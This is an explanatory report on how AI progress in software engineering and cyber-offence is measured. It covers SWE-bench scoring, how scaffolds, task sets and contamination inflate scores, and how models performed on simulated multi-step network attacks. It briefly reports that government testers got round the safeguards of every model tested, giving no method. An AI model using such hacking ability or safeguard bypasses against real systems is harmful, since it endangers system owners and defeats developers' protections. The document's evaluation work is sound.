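# AI progress in software engineering and cyber-offence: the evidence and its use in policy

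## What is measured, and the claim that brought it into policy

Since 2023, AI systems have taken on a growing share of skilled work in software engineering and cyber-offence. Software engineering means writing, testing and repairing programs. Cyber-offence means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in, steal data or cause damage. Researchers track progress in both by giving AI systems tasks that are scored in a fixed way, comparing the systems with human experts, and studying how programmers and attackers use them in practice. Companies use the results when deciding how to release a model, and governments use them when writing rules or warning businesses about attacks.

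Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, used such results to argue for legislation in *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024. Its evidence on cyber risk takes up one paragraph. Anthropic wrote that models had advanced rapidly on coding tasks and on tests of cyber-offence, but it gave figures only for coding. They came from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) of real faults from open-source Python projects. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks in October 2023, Devin 13.5% in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% in October 2024. Anthropic also reported that its Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, had found that the models of the day could "already assist on a broad range of cyber offense-related tasks". The company expected the next generation, which would be able to plan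 over long, multi-step tasks, to be even more effective.

A public score, an unpublished finding and a forecast appear together here, and each needs different support. Outsiders can rerun the tests behind the score, so the main doubt is about what the tests measure. Readers had to take the red team's finding on trust because Anthropic did not name the tasks, give success rates, or say how much the models had helped or whom they had helped. Nobody could judge the forecast until later, but Anthropic's reason for it, longer planning, gave readers something specific to watch for.

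### What a score belongs to

Anthropic wrote that "models" had improved, but its three examples were two models and an agent. The models, Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are large neural networks that learn mostly from text, take text as input and produce text. Devin, a product of the startup Cognition, is an agent, which is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, and works in steps until it stops or runs out of budget. Given a faulty program, an agent opens files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. The software around the model, called the scaffold, makes this possible by passing the model's commands to a computer and returning the results. It also holds the instructions and any memory the agent has.

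So a score measures a model and its scaffold together, and a better scaffold can raise it while the model stays the same. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), this gain on SWE-bench was largest in late 2024, about when Anthropic was writing. The best scaffolds from outside developers then raised average success by almost 40% over the strongest model with a minimal scaffold. Some of the rise from 1.96% to 49% therefore reflects progress in the software around the models. The three scores also came from different set-ups, and the last was on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers had judged fair.

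Scores also depend on how many tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write, testers let an agent use in one attempt at a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%, and that about 8% of AISI's own hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. If the success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, the score understates what the agent could do with a larger budget.

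Choosing a budget is one part of elicitation, testers' effort to get a model's best performance. Two weeks of concentrated work on one agent's tools and instructions raised its success rate on a set of AISI's hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators, tells testers to tune their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another, because prompts tuned on the test tasks may not work well on others.

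Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, also raises scores. SWE-bench's design creates this risk because the faults and their human repairs are on public websites, where developers can gather training text. A model trained on a repair may reproduce it without solving the problem.

Scores kept rising, whatever the causes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. When scores are this close to 100%, the benchmark can barely distinguish one strong model from another.

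### What "assist" could mean

The red team's finding was about hacking itself, which has its own terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an attacker could use. For example, a program might set aside room for a name of 64 letters but have a vulnerability because it never checks the name's length. An over-long name written to spill into neighbouring memory and make the program run the attacker's instructions is an exploit. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the software's maintainers don't know about it, so no fix exists.

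According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), people take days or weeks to turn a vulnerability into a sophisticated exploit, but researchers had done it in hours with models older than Mythos. The analysis traces AI discovery of vulnerabilities back to 2024, when Google's Project Zero reported the first previously unknown vulnerability found by an AI model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500.

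It remains unclear what Anthropic meant by "assist" in 2024. A model could assist by explaining a known flaw to a beginner or by saving a professional an afternoon of typing, without carrying out an attack alone. Testers measure assistance by having one group of people attempt a task with the model and another attempt it with the usual resources, such as internet search. The difference in their results is the uplift. Testers measure autonomy by giving an agent a target and letting it work without help. Uplift can be high when autonomy is low, because a model that goes wrong after ten steps may still greatly help an expert who can correct it.

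Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) supplied some of the missing detail. In under a year, Claude had gone from solving less than a quarter of a public set of high-school hacking exercises to solving nearly all of them. The team also wrote new exercises to make sure that the improvement did not come from memorised answers. With experts at Carnegie Mellon University, it tested models on simulated networks of about 50 computers. The models could not succeed unaided, but with a toolkit that cybersecurity researchers had built for them, they needed only simple instructions to replicate an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

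This is good evidence that the models had real hacking skill. It is weaker evidence for the claim of October 2024, because it concerns what a model does by itself or with better tools, and hardly touches how much a person gains from having one. Anthropic did describe comparisons of people with and without a model in that post, but they dealt with biological weapons. Methods for such studies are still unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its draft guidance for comment only in November 2026, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's current term for AI.)

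What a person gains also depends on safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what users can get from a model. Testers switch safeguards off to measure what the model can do and leave them on to measure what a customer can get from it. The two results may differ less than developers want, because AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. The effort required varied widely. For requests about biological misuse, it took ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can easily remove its refusals and run it without any filter.

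### How the forecast fared

Anthropic had tied its forecast to long, multi-step tasks, and later tests check it fairly directly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that they still struggled with attacks that required success at several stages. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, from August 2024 to February 2026, on two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps against a corporate network and one of seven steps against an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily as the models received more computing power during the attempt, with no observed plateau. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both attacks, the corporate one in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

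The forecast was right about the direction, but it is less clear how much that means outside the laboratory. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the agent started with a foothold inside. AISI draws no conclusion about defended, real-world systems.

### Why testers measure coding and hacking side by side

Anthropic offered scores for repairing Python programs as evidence about cyber risk. The argument for this starts from the skills that repairing and attacking software share. A programmer who repairs a fault in someone else's project has to read unfamiliar code, guess where the fault is, run tools to check the guess and adjust when the result is an error. An attacker looking for a way into the same project does much the same. For example, someone who notices that a program never checks the length of a name can either add the check or write an over-long name to attack the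 program. AISI calls these abilities dual-use for this reason.

The measurements also give some evidence that software engineering and cyber-offence are alike. AISI found that a larger token budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit. In both fields, the agent sees at once whether the code or exploit works, and so whether to try something else. By contrast, on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the tokens an agent needed rose in a similar way with the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's.

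The two skills have also improved at a similar pace. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It derived a figure of 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, a non-profit evaluator. This similarity doesn't prove that one skill produces the other. Models were also improving at mathematics and science over the same period, and a general gain in reasoning would improve both software engineering and hacking. AISI cautiously describes software engineering as related to cyber "but broader".

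The skills differ in several ways. A programmer on a SWE-bench task has the source code and a description of the fault. An attacker often has only the compiled program and must work out what it does from that, which is called reverse engineering. Attackers must also find out which computers are on a network and move from one to the next, ideally without being noticed. In 2025, Anthropic found Claude 3.7 Sonnet weak at reverse engineering and this kind of reconnaissance, while its scores on hacking exercises were rising fast. A programmer's repair has to leave the rest of the program working and make sense to the next person who reads it, whereas an exploit may need to work only once.

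The *Best Practice* guidance uses the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. SWE-bench is a reasonably good measure of the reading and debugging that much hacking requires, but it contains no network to explore and no defender to evade, so a score of 49% could not by itself establish that a model was dangerous. Tests made for hacking can be narrow too. Most of the about fifteen cyber benchmarks that the research group Epoch AI gathered measure how well AI constructs exploits, which is one stage of an attack.

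### Who does the measuring

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their own models before release. They have the fullest access to the models, but also a commercial interest in the results. AISI, which the British government founded in 2023, has tested more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable models of their time.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, took the name CAISI in June 2025. An executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and NIST now calls the body the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

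METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. It once listed finding new exploits and fixes among the things AI would probably be able to do one day, but removed the entry because AI systems now do it. METR takes no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free tokens from them, and AISI is among its funders, so these bodies are not fully separate.

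Academics build many of the tests that everyone else runs. SWE-bench, for example, came from a university group. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it could find no public exploit benchmark hard enough for the model. It instead had the model search for zero-days, which can show that an ability exists but doesn't measure it precisely. Anthropic says that within about a month, researchers had produced two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and worked with the company to run the model on them.

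## How SWE-bench works, and what the rise from 2% to 49% consists of

The researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago who built SWE-bench thought existing coding tests had become too easy. Most of those tests asked for a few lines of self-contained code, whereas someone repairing a real program first has to find the fault among thousands of files. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report faults or request features in "issues". Developers submit fixes as "pull requests", which the project's maintainers merge into the code if they accept them. A merged pull request therefore pairs a real problem with a solution the maintainers approved. It often includes tests, short programs that run part of the code and check the result.

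### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. They ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the human fix, and kept it only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They dropped candidates that would not install or run, and tried to drop those whose tests called a function that the human fix had introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks.

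This procedure needs little human judgement, so anyone can easily repeat it on newer pull requests, but it spreads the tasks unevenly across projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 tasks and SymPy, an algebra program, supplies 386, while Flask, another website framework, supplies 11. More than half of the score therefore depends on Django and SymPy.

For each task, the AI system receives the issue (195 words on average) and the project's code from before the fix (438,000 lines on average). It has to produce a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. In the median task, the developers' own patch, known as the gold patch, changes about 15 lines in a single function, and much of the difficulty lies in finding those lines.

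Two sets of tests, both hidden from the system, determine whether a task is solved. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the faulty code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the system has resolved the issue. The pass-to-pass tests already passed before the fix, so they check whether the system has broken anything else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes, so a patch that fixes the issue but fails one pass-to-pass test gets no credit. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

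### One task from issue to verdict

One of the tasks comes from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Its `subplots` function draws several charts side by side, and the `sharey` option makes them share a vertical axis. A user reported that the option accepted `True` but gave an error for `1`, although Python generally treats the two as equivalent. The issue included a two-line program that triggered the error, the error message, and a sentence saying the user expected `1` and `0` to work.

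The cause was a line that translated the value into one of the words the rest of the function uses, but only if the value was strictly `True` or `False`. The number 1 was therefore left untranslated, and it wasn't in the list of permitted words. Claude 2 widened the check to include 1 and 0. Matplotlib's developers had instead made the function translate anything that isn't text, and had removed an old warning that no longer served a purpose.

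Claude 2's patch passed the one fail-to-pass test and all 39 pass-to-pass tests, so the task counted as solved. Jimenez and colleagues thought the developers' patch was cleaner and easier to read, but the tests don't measure that. The researchers had made this attempt easier by giving Claude 2 the file that needed changing.

The pass-to-pass tests and the stricter fail-to-pass tests matter most when a patch is nearly right. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, the reported bug was that a formatting option had no effect on one section of the page. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this kind of work, edited the correct function but made it behave as if the option were always on. The patch failed a test that switched the option off, so the task counted as unsolved.

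### Three scores from three set-ups

Anthropic presented its three figures as progress on "a test set of real-world coding problems", although the set-ups behind them differed.

Claude 2 solved 45 of the 2,294 tasks, or 1.96%. It could not open files or run programs. A search tool ranked the project's files by the words they shared with the issue and put as many as would fit into the prompt, and Claude 2 then wrote a patch in a single reply. At the prompt size that produced the 1.96% score, in about 65% of the tasks the search found none of the files that needed changing. A larger prompt included more of the right files, but the score fell to 1.22%, apparently because the model had trouble finding the relevant lines among the rest. More than half of the patches were too badly formatted to apply to the code. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the developers had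 edited, it still solved only 4.8% of the tasks.

Five months later, Devin could search the project on its own, edit files and run tests, for up to 45 minutes per task. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes a task in which Devin copied a line from the issue, ran a test, got an error because the line used an undefined variable, and corrected it. Claude 2 could not run tests, so it had no chance to notice such a mistake. Devin took more than ten minutes on 72% of the tasks it solved, which suggests that much of its success came from repeated attempts.

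To save time, Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 tasks. Devin solved 79 of them, or 13.86%. Anthropic gave the figure as 13.5%, which would be 77 tasks, and didn't explain the difference. The difference is too small to matter, because a random sample of this size has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% by solving 245 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic used a simple scaffold of a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model chose each step and continued until it judged the work finished or reached the limit on how much text it could process. Some attempts took more than 100 turns.

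### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its risk assessments but found that some tasks were close to impossible. For example, a hidden test might require the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentioned. To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers who knew Python (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks and rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. OpenAI excluded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. This rule, together with other faults the reviewers flagged, removed 68.3% of the tasks.

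From the remaining tasks, OpenAI included as many as it could that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. Even so, the reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks in Verified would take more than an hour for an engineer who already knew the project, and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

The change of task set roughly doubled GPT-4o's score, from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on Verified, with the best of the publicly available scaffolds that OpenAI tried. Easier tasks could explain only a small part of this rise. Tasks estimated to take more than an hour fell from about 22% of the total to 9%, but even if GPT-4o had failed all of them, their smaller share would have raised its score only to about 19%. OpenAI also found that scores rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as one would expect if it had mainly removed unfair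 tasks.

Anthropic's last figure, 49%, is therefore about twice what the same system would have scored on the original set, which was used for Claude 2 and Devin. Its score there would have been roughly 24%, or about 540 of the 2,294 tasks. This fits the public ranking of August 2024, where the best agents scored 20% on the original set. All 500 Verified tasks belong to the original set, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have solved at least 245 of the 2,294 tasks, or 10.7%, even if it had failed all the others. A more consistent version of Anthropic's series would be 2%, 14% and about 24%.

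### What the scaffold contributed

The effect of a scaffold is clearest when the model stays the same. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), including several of the SWE-bench researchers, gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands designed for a language model. One command showed 100 lines of a file at a time, another searched the project and returned no more than 50 results, and a third edited files, rejecting any change with broken syntax and explaining the error. With retrieved files and a single reply, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the full benchmark, about 30 tasks. As an agent with these commands, it solved 12.47%, or 286 tasks.

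That score is within the margin of error of Devin's. GPT-4 Turbo dates from November 2023, a month after the Claude 2 result, so the step from 2% to 14% required only a suitable way of connecting a model to a computer, not a better model than those available when SWE-bench appeared.

Yang and colleagues also used SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 easier tasks, to measure how much of the gain came from the special commands. GPT-4 Turbo solved 8 tasks from retrieved files, 33 with an ordinary command line and 54 (18%) with the SWE-agent commands. Removing the editing command lowered the score to 10.3%. A search tool that showed results one by one was worse than no special search tool, because the model looked at every result until its budget ran out.

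The agent also cost more to run, averaging $1.59 per solved task against $0.13 for the single reply. Part of the apparent gain from software therefore comes from spending about twelve times as much.

Claude 3 Opus gained less, going from 3.79% with retrieved files to 10.46% as an agent. It beat GPT-4 Turbo in the first set-up and lost to it in the second. Yang and colleagues had developed their commands with GPT-4 Turbo, which may have favoured that model. GPT-4 Turbo had also been worse at writing patches in the required format, a skill it no longer needed once it could edit files directly.

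### Dividing up the rise

Published results for Claude 3 Opus allow the rise from 1.96% to 49% to be divided into four steps, only one of which changes two things at once. The last step uses scores from Anthropic's *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which compares several Claude models on the same scaffold.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Score | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
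| Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | Retrieved files, full set | 1.96% to 3.79% | 1.9 |
| Retrieved files to SWE-agent | Claude 3 Opus, full set | 3.79% to 10.46% | 2.8 |
| Full set to Verified, and SWE-agent to Anthropic's scaffold | Claude 3 Opus | 10.46% to 22% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus to the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's scaffold, Verified | 22% to 49% | 2.2 |

The four factors multiply to 25, which is the whole rise from 1.96% to 49%. The two changes of model account for a factor of about 4.3 and the move to an agent for 2.8. The third step changed both the task set and the scaffold, but its factor of 2.1 is almost the same as the doubling in GPT-4o's score when the task set changed, so the task set probably explains nearly all of it. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where better models account for about 45% of the rise, scaffolds for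 a little over 30% and the cleaner task set for a little under 25%.

These shares are rough, and the scaffold's is the least certain because it depends on the model used to measure it. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by a factor of 9.5 when it was run as an agent. If we used that factor instead of the 2.8 for Claude 3 Opus, scaffolds would explain 70% of the rise and better models less than 10%. The lower factor seems more appropriate because Claude 3 Opus comes from the same family as the models at both ends of the series, but one model is not much to base an estimate on.

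The factor for the newest model may also be too high, because Anthropic designed its scaffold around the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An older model might have done better with tools adapted to it.

Models and scaffolds also do not contribute separately, because an agent's tools are useful only if the model can detect a failed attempt and try something else. The two agent studies suggest that models became better at this during 2024. In the SWE-agent runs, GPT-4 Turbo usually succeeded early or not at all, with a median of 12 steps for the tasks it solved, and Yang and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would help much. In October, Anthropic reported that many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful runs had taken hundreds of turns, and that it corrected itself more often than older models did. A retrieval test with a single reply would not have measured most of that improvement.

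The clearest evidence about models alone comes from comparing the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older version scored 33.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the newer one 49% (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Anthropic ran both with the same scaffold and tasks, so the newer version solved nearly 80 more of the 500 tasks because the model had improved. This large gain supports Anthropic's argument about rapid progress better than the longer series it quoted.

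### From 49% to 93.9%

Scores on Verified kept rising through 2025. OpenAI's o3 reached 69.1% in April, and Claude Opus 4.1 later took the lead with 74.5%, according to McKay's *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1, Beats OpenAI's o3*. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, cutting the number of unsolved tasks from about 95 to about 30.

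Differences of a point or two in this series mean little, because developers did not always run the same tasks or use the same prompts. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because the rest did not run reliably on their computers. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from about 72% to 76% on all 500. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's announcements, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 81.42% with a modified prompt. The model scored 80.8% with the standard settings.

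Scaffolds came to matter less on this benchmark as models improved. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced an agent written in 100 lines of Python that reached 65%, well above what Anthropic's larger effort had achieved nine months before. The team also keeps a separate ranking in which every model has only a command line, so that differences in scaffolds don't affect the comparison. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists results from February 2026 for models on three different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79% across the three, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 68.4% to 76%. The strongest models could apparently manage with a plain command line, which GPT-4 Turbo had struggled to use two years earlier.

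So the later part of the rise, from 49% to 93.9%, probably came mostly from the models, since the task set did not change and scaffolds probably contributed little. A model can score higher because it has become better at programming or because it saw the answers in training. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that faulty tests and memorised answers had made Verified useless for comparing the best models. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

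### SWE-bench Pro and what came after

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Like the original, it takes tasks from the history of real projects and scores solutions with hidden tests, but the tasks tend to be longer and to require changes in several files. Codesota, a site that catalogues benchmarks, lists 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects. Scale AI divided them into a public set, a set from commercial code and a set that it holds back. Keeping some tasks private makes it harder for the answers to end up in training data. Companies normally quote scores on the 731 public tasks.

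Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are further apart on Pro than on Verified, the older benchmark. A summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *SWE-bench*, lists Opus 4.6 at 80.8% on Verified and 53.4% on Pro, and Mythos Preview at 93.9% and 77.8%. Mythos Preview therefore leads by 13 points on Verified and 24 on Pro.

The advantage did not last long. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% (about 170 tasks to 587) in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. On Verified, the rise from 33% to about 81% took about eighteen months. According to the software vendor Morph, 80.3% is the score Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5 at launch. On 1 September 2026, that model still led the tracker that Morph quotes, with 80.0%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 64.6%.

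Some of this rise again comes from the software around the model. In Scale AI's own ranking, where every model uses the same scaffold, the highest score was 59.1%, for GPT-5.4. Morph estimates that developers' own scaffolds add 15 to 30 points. This may overstate the effect, because Scale AI had not yet listed the newest Claude models, but it is much larger than the one or two points that separate scaffolds for a strong model on Verified. The difference is probably larger because longer tasks leave more room for a scaffold to help, by keeping track of what the agent has done or by giving it a larger token budget.

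OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of Pro as well, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, instead of tasks taken from old pull requests. The SWE-bench researchers have moved away from single repairs. In their CodeClash, from November 2025, models work towards a goal instead of completing a defined task, and in ProgramBench, from May 2026, they write a substantial program from scratch.

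By 2026, Anthropic had changed its case for rapid progress. The Decoder reports that the company now cites the length of task its models can complete, which it says doubles about every four months, and their success rate on open-ended problems from its own engineering work. These problems are closer to programmers' daily work than a 15-line repair to Django is, but they lack SWE-bench's main strength as public evidence, which is that outsiders can rerun it.

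## Audits of the coding benchmarks: faulty tests and memorised answers

A SWE-bench score can be too low because a hidden test requires something the issue never mentions, so correct patches fail. It can also be too high, because the tests check too little or the model was trained on the answer. Since 2025, OpenAI and several academic groups have looked for such faults by reviewing tasks, writing extra tests and probing what models have memorised.

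### Tests that reject correct patches

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising, and OpenAI investigated whether the cause was the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. All 82 had passed a review by three developers when Verified was created in 2024.

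In 49 of the tasks (35.5%), the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its class diagrams to show type hints, which specify what kind of value a variable holds. Pylint's developers wrote a new function for this, `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly with a differently named function therefore fails with an import error before the tests check anything.

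In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, a pull request to the algebra program SymPy fixed three bugs in `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description mentions only one of them, that the function misses zero as a solution, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the bug they were told about and failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other problems.

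OpenAI later reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro in a similar way. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task. OpenAI reports that 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were judged broken in the agent review and 249 (34.1%) in the engineers' review. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall and therefore stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro.

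These totals include tasks that are too easy because their tests are weak. Weak tests were the most commonly chosen fault for 9.4% of tasks in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agent review. Without those tasks, the two reviews are close, with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions in about 25% of tasks in the engineers' review and 23% in the agent review.

OpenAI was criticising a benchmark on which its competitor Anthropic had the best score. Scale AI, which built Pro, had an interest in defending it but found much the same problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, report repairing or dropping 480 of the 731 tasks. About half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or its set-up. For instance, some grading scripts ran a project's entire test suite and exhausted the computer's memory. In 156 tasks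 (21% of the 731), the tests required something that the instructions omitted or contradicted.

The team generally corrected the instructions and left the tests alone. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, then had to solve each task using the new instructions. One task was to build a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but a system that followed the instructions would report "Sample.app". No system had solved this task. Once the instructions included removing ".app", all five systems that the team tried solved the task.

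Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the new version, failing four. The best score on the old version had been 80.3%. Newer models account for some of the difference, but much of Pro's apparent difficulty probably came from its faults. Before the repairs, every system had failed 18 of 27 tasks whose instructions the team later corrected. Afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15 of them.

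### Tests that accept wrong patches

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for their own fix, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the projects' tests on the patches that three agents had used to pass SWE-bench Verified tasks. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

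They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix. Almost 30% of the patches behaved differently. Developers can often repair a fault in several acceptable ways, so these patches weren't necessarily wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of them by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. Combining both checks, they estimated that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated scores by a little over six points.

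One of the wrong patches concerned a SymPy function that creates points. When the user switched off automatic evaluation, the function raised an error about imaginary coordinates even if there were none. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, which removed the error but also let the function accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. No test in the benchmark covered that case.

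Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also used a language model to write extra tests, and reviewed by hand the cases where a passing patch and the gold patch gave different results. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. One task was to write a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test used data with gaps in both columns, so it passed a patch that gave an error when only one column had a gap. They also found that SWE-bench's software for reading test results had recorded some test names wrongly, which affected 271 tasks. After they corrected both problems, 169 patches no longer passed, and about a quarter of the entries on the public ranking changed position.

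*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively and found many more failures. A language model first wrote tests for code near each fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches and, for each one that passed the tests, added a test to catch it. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed from the 30 best agents on the ranking, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

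This rate may be too high, as the researchers' main example suggests. A Django issue asked for a new way of handing a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. 25 patches without that conversion passed the original test but fail the new one, which supplies a number as the password. Code that handles any password is better, but the issue did not mention numeric passwords, and OpenAI would count a test of unstated behaviour as a fault in the benchmark. The researchers used a language model to find and loosen tests tied too closely to the gold patch, but it may have missed some. The 11% estimate is more cautious because people judged whether each difference was an error, although it is based on only 77 patches from three agents.

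### Answers the models had seen

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task. GPT-5 was given the task's description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. Another model judged how much task-specific information the answers contained, and a check made sure that GPT-5's questions did not reveal too much.

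All three models reproduced material from some tasks. Given a fragment of a Django issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition that the developers had added. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, from the task's identification number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The developers' fix had deleted those lines, so Claude could have learned them from any earlier copy of Astropy without having seen the fix. OpenAI gave examples but no count of affected tasks, so its probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores.

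Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried to separate memory from skill by comparing similar tasks. They gave ten models only an issue and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of Verified tasks. No model exceeded about 55% on tasks from other popular Python projects. Some Verified issues mention a file, but the gap remained without those issues.

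Part of that gap could come from general familiarity with the projects, which human experts also have. The researchers also tested whether models remembered the fixes themselves. They showed each model only the code just before each change and checked whether it continued the code exactly as the developers had. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one changed passage in 12.1% of Verified tasks and Claude 4 Opus in 31.6%. A model can also guess a short change correctly, and they did not run this test on unfamiliar code, so these percentages probably overstate memorisation.

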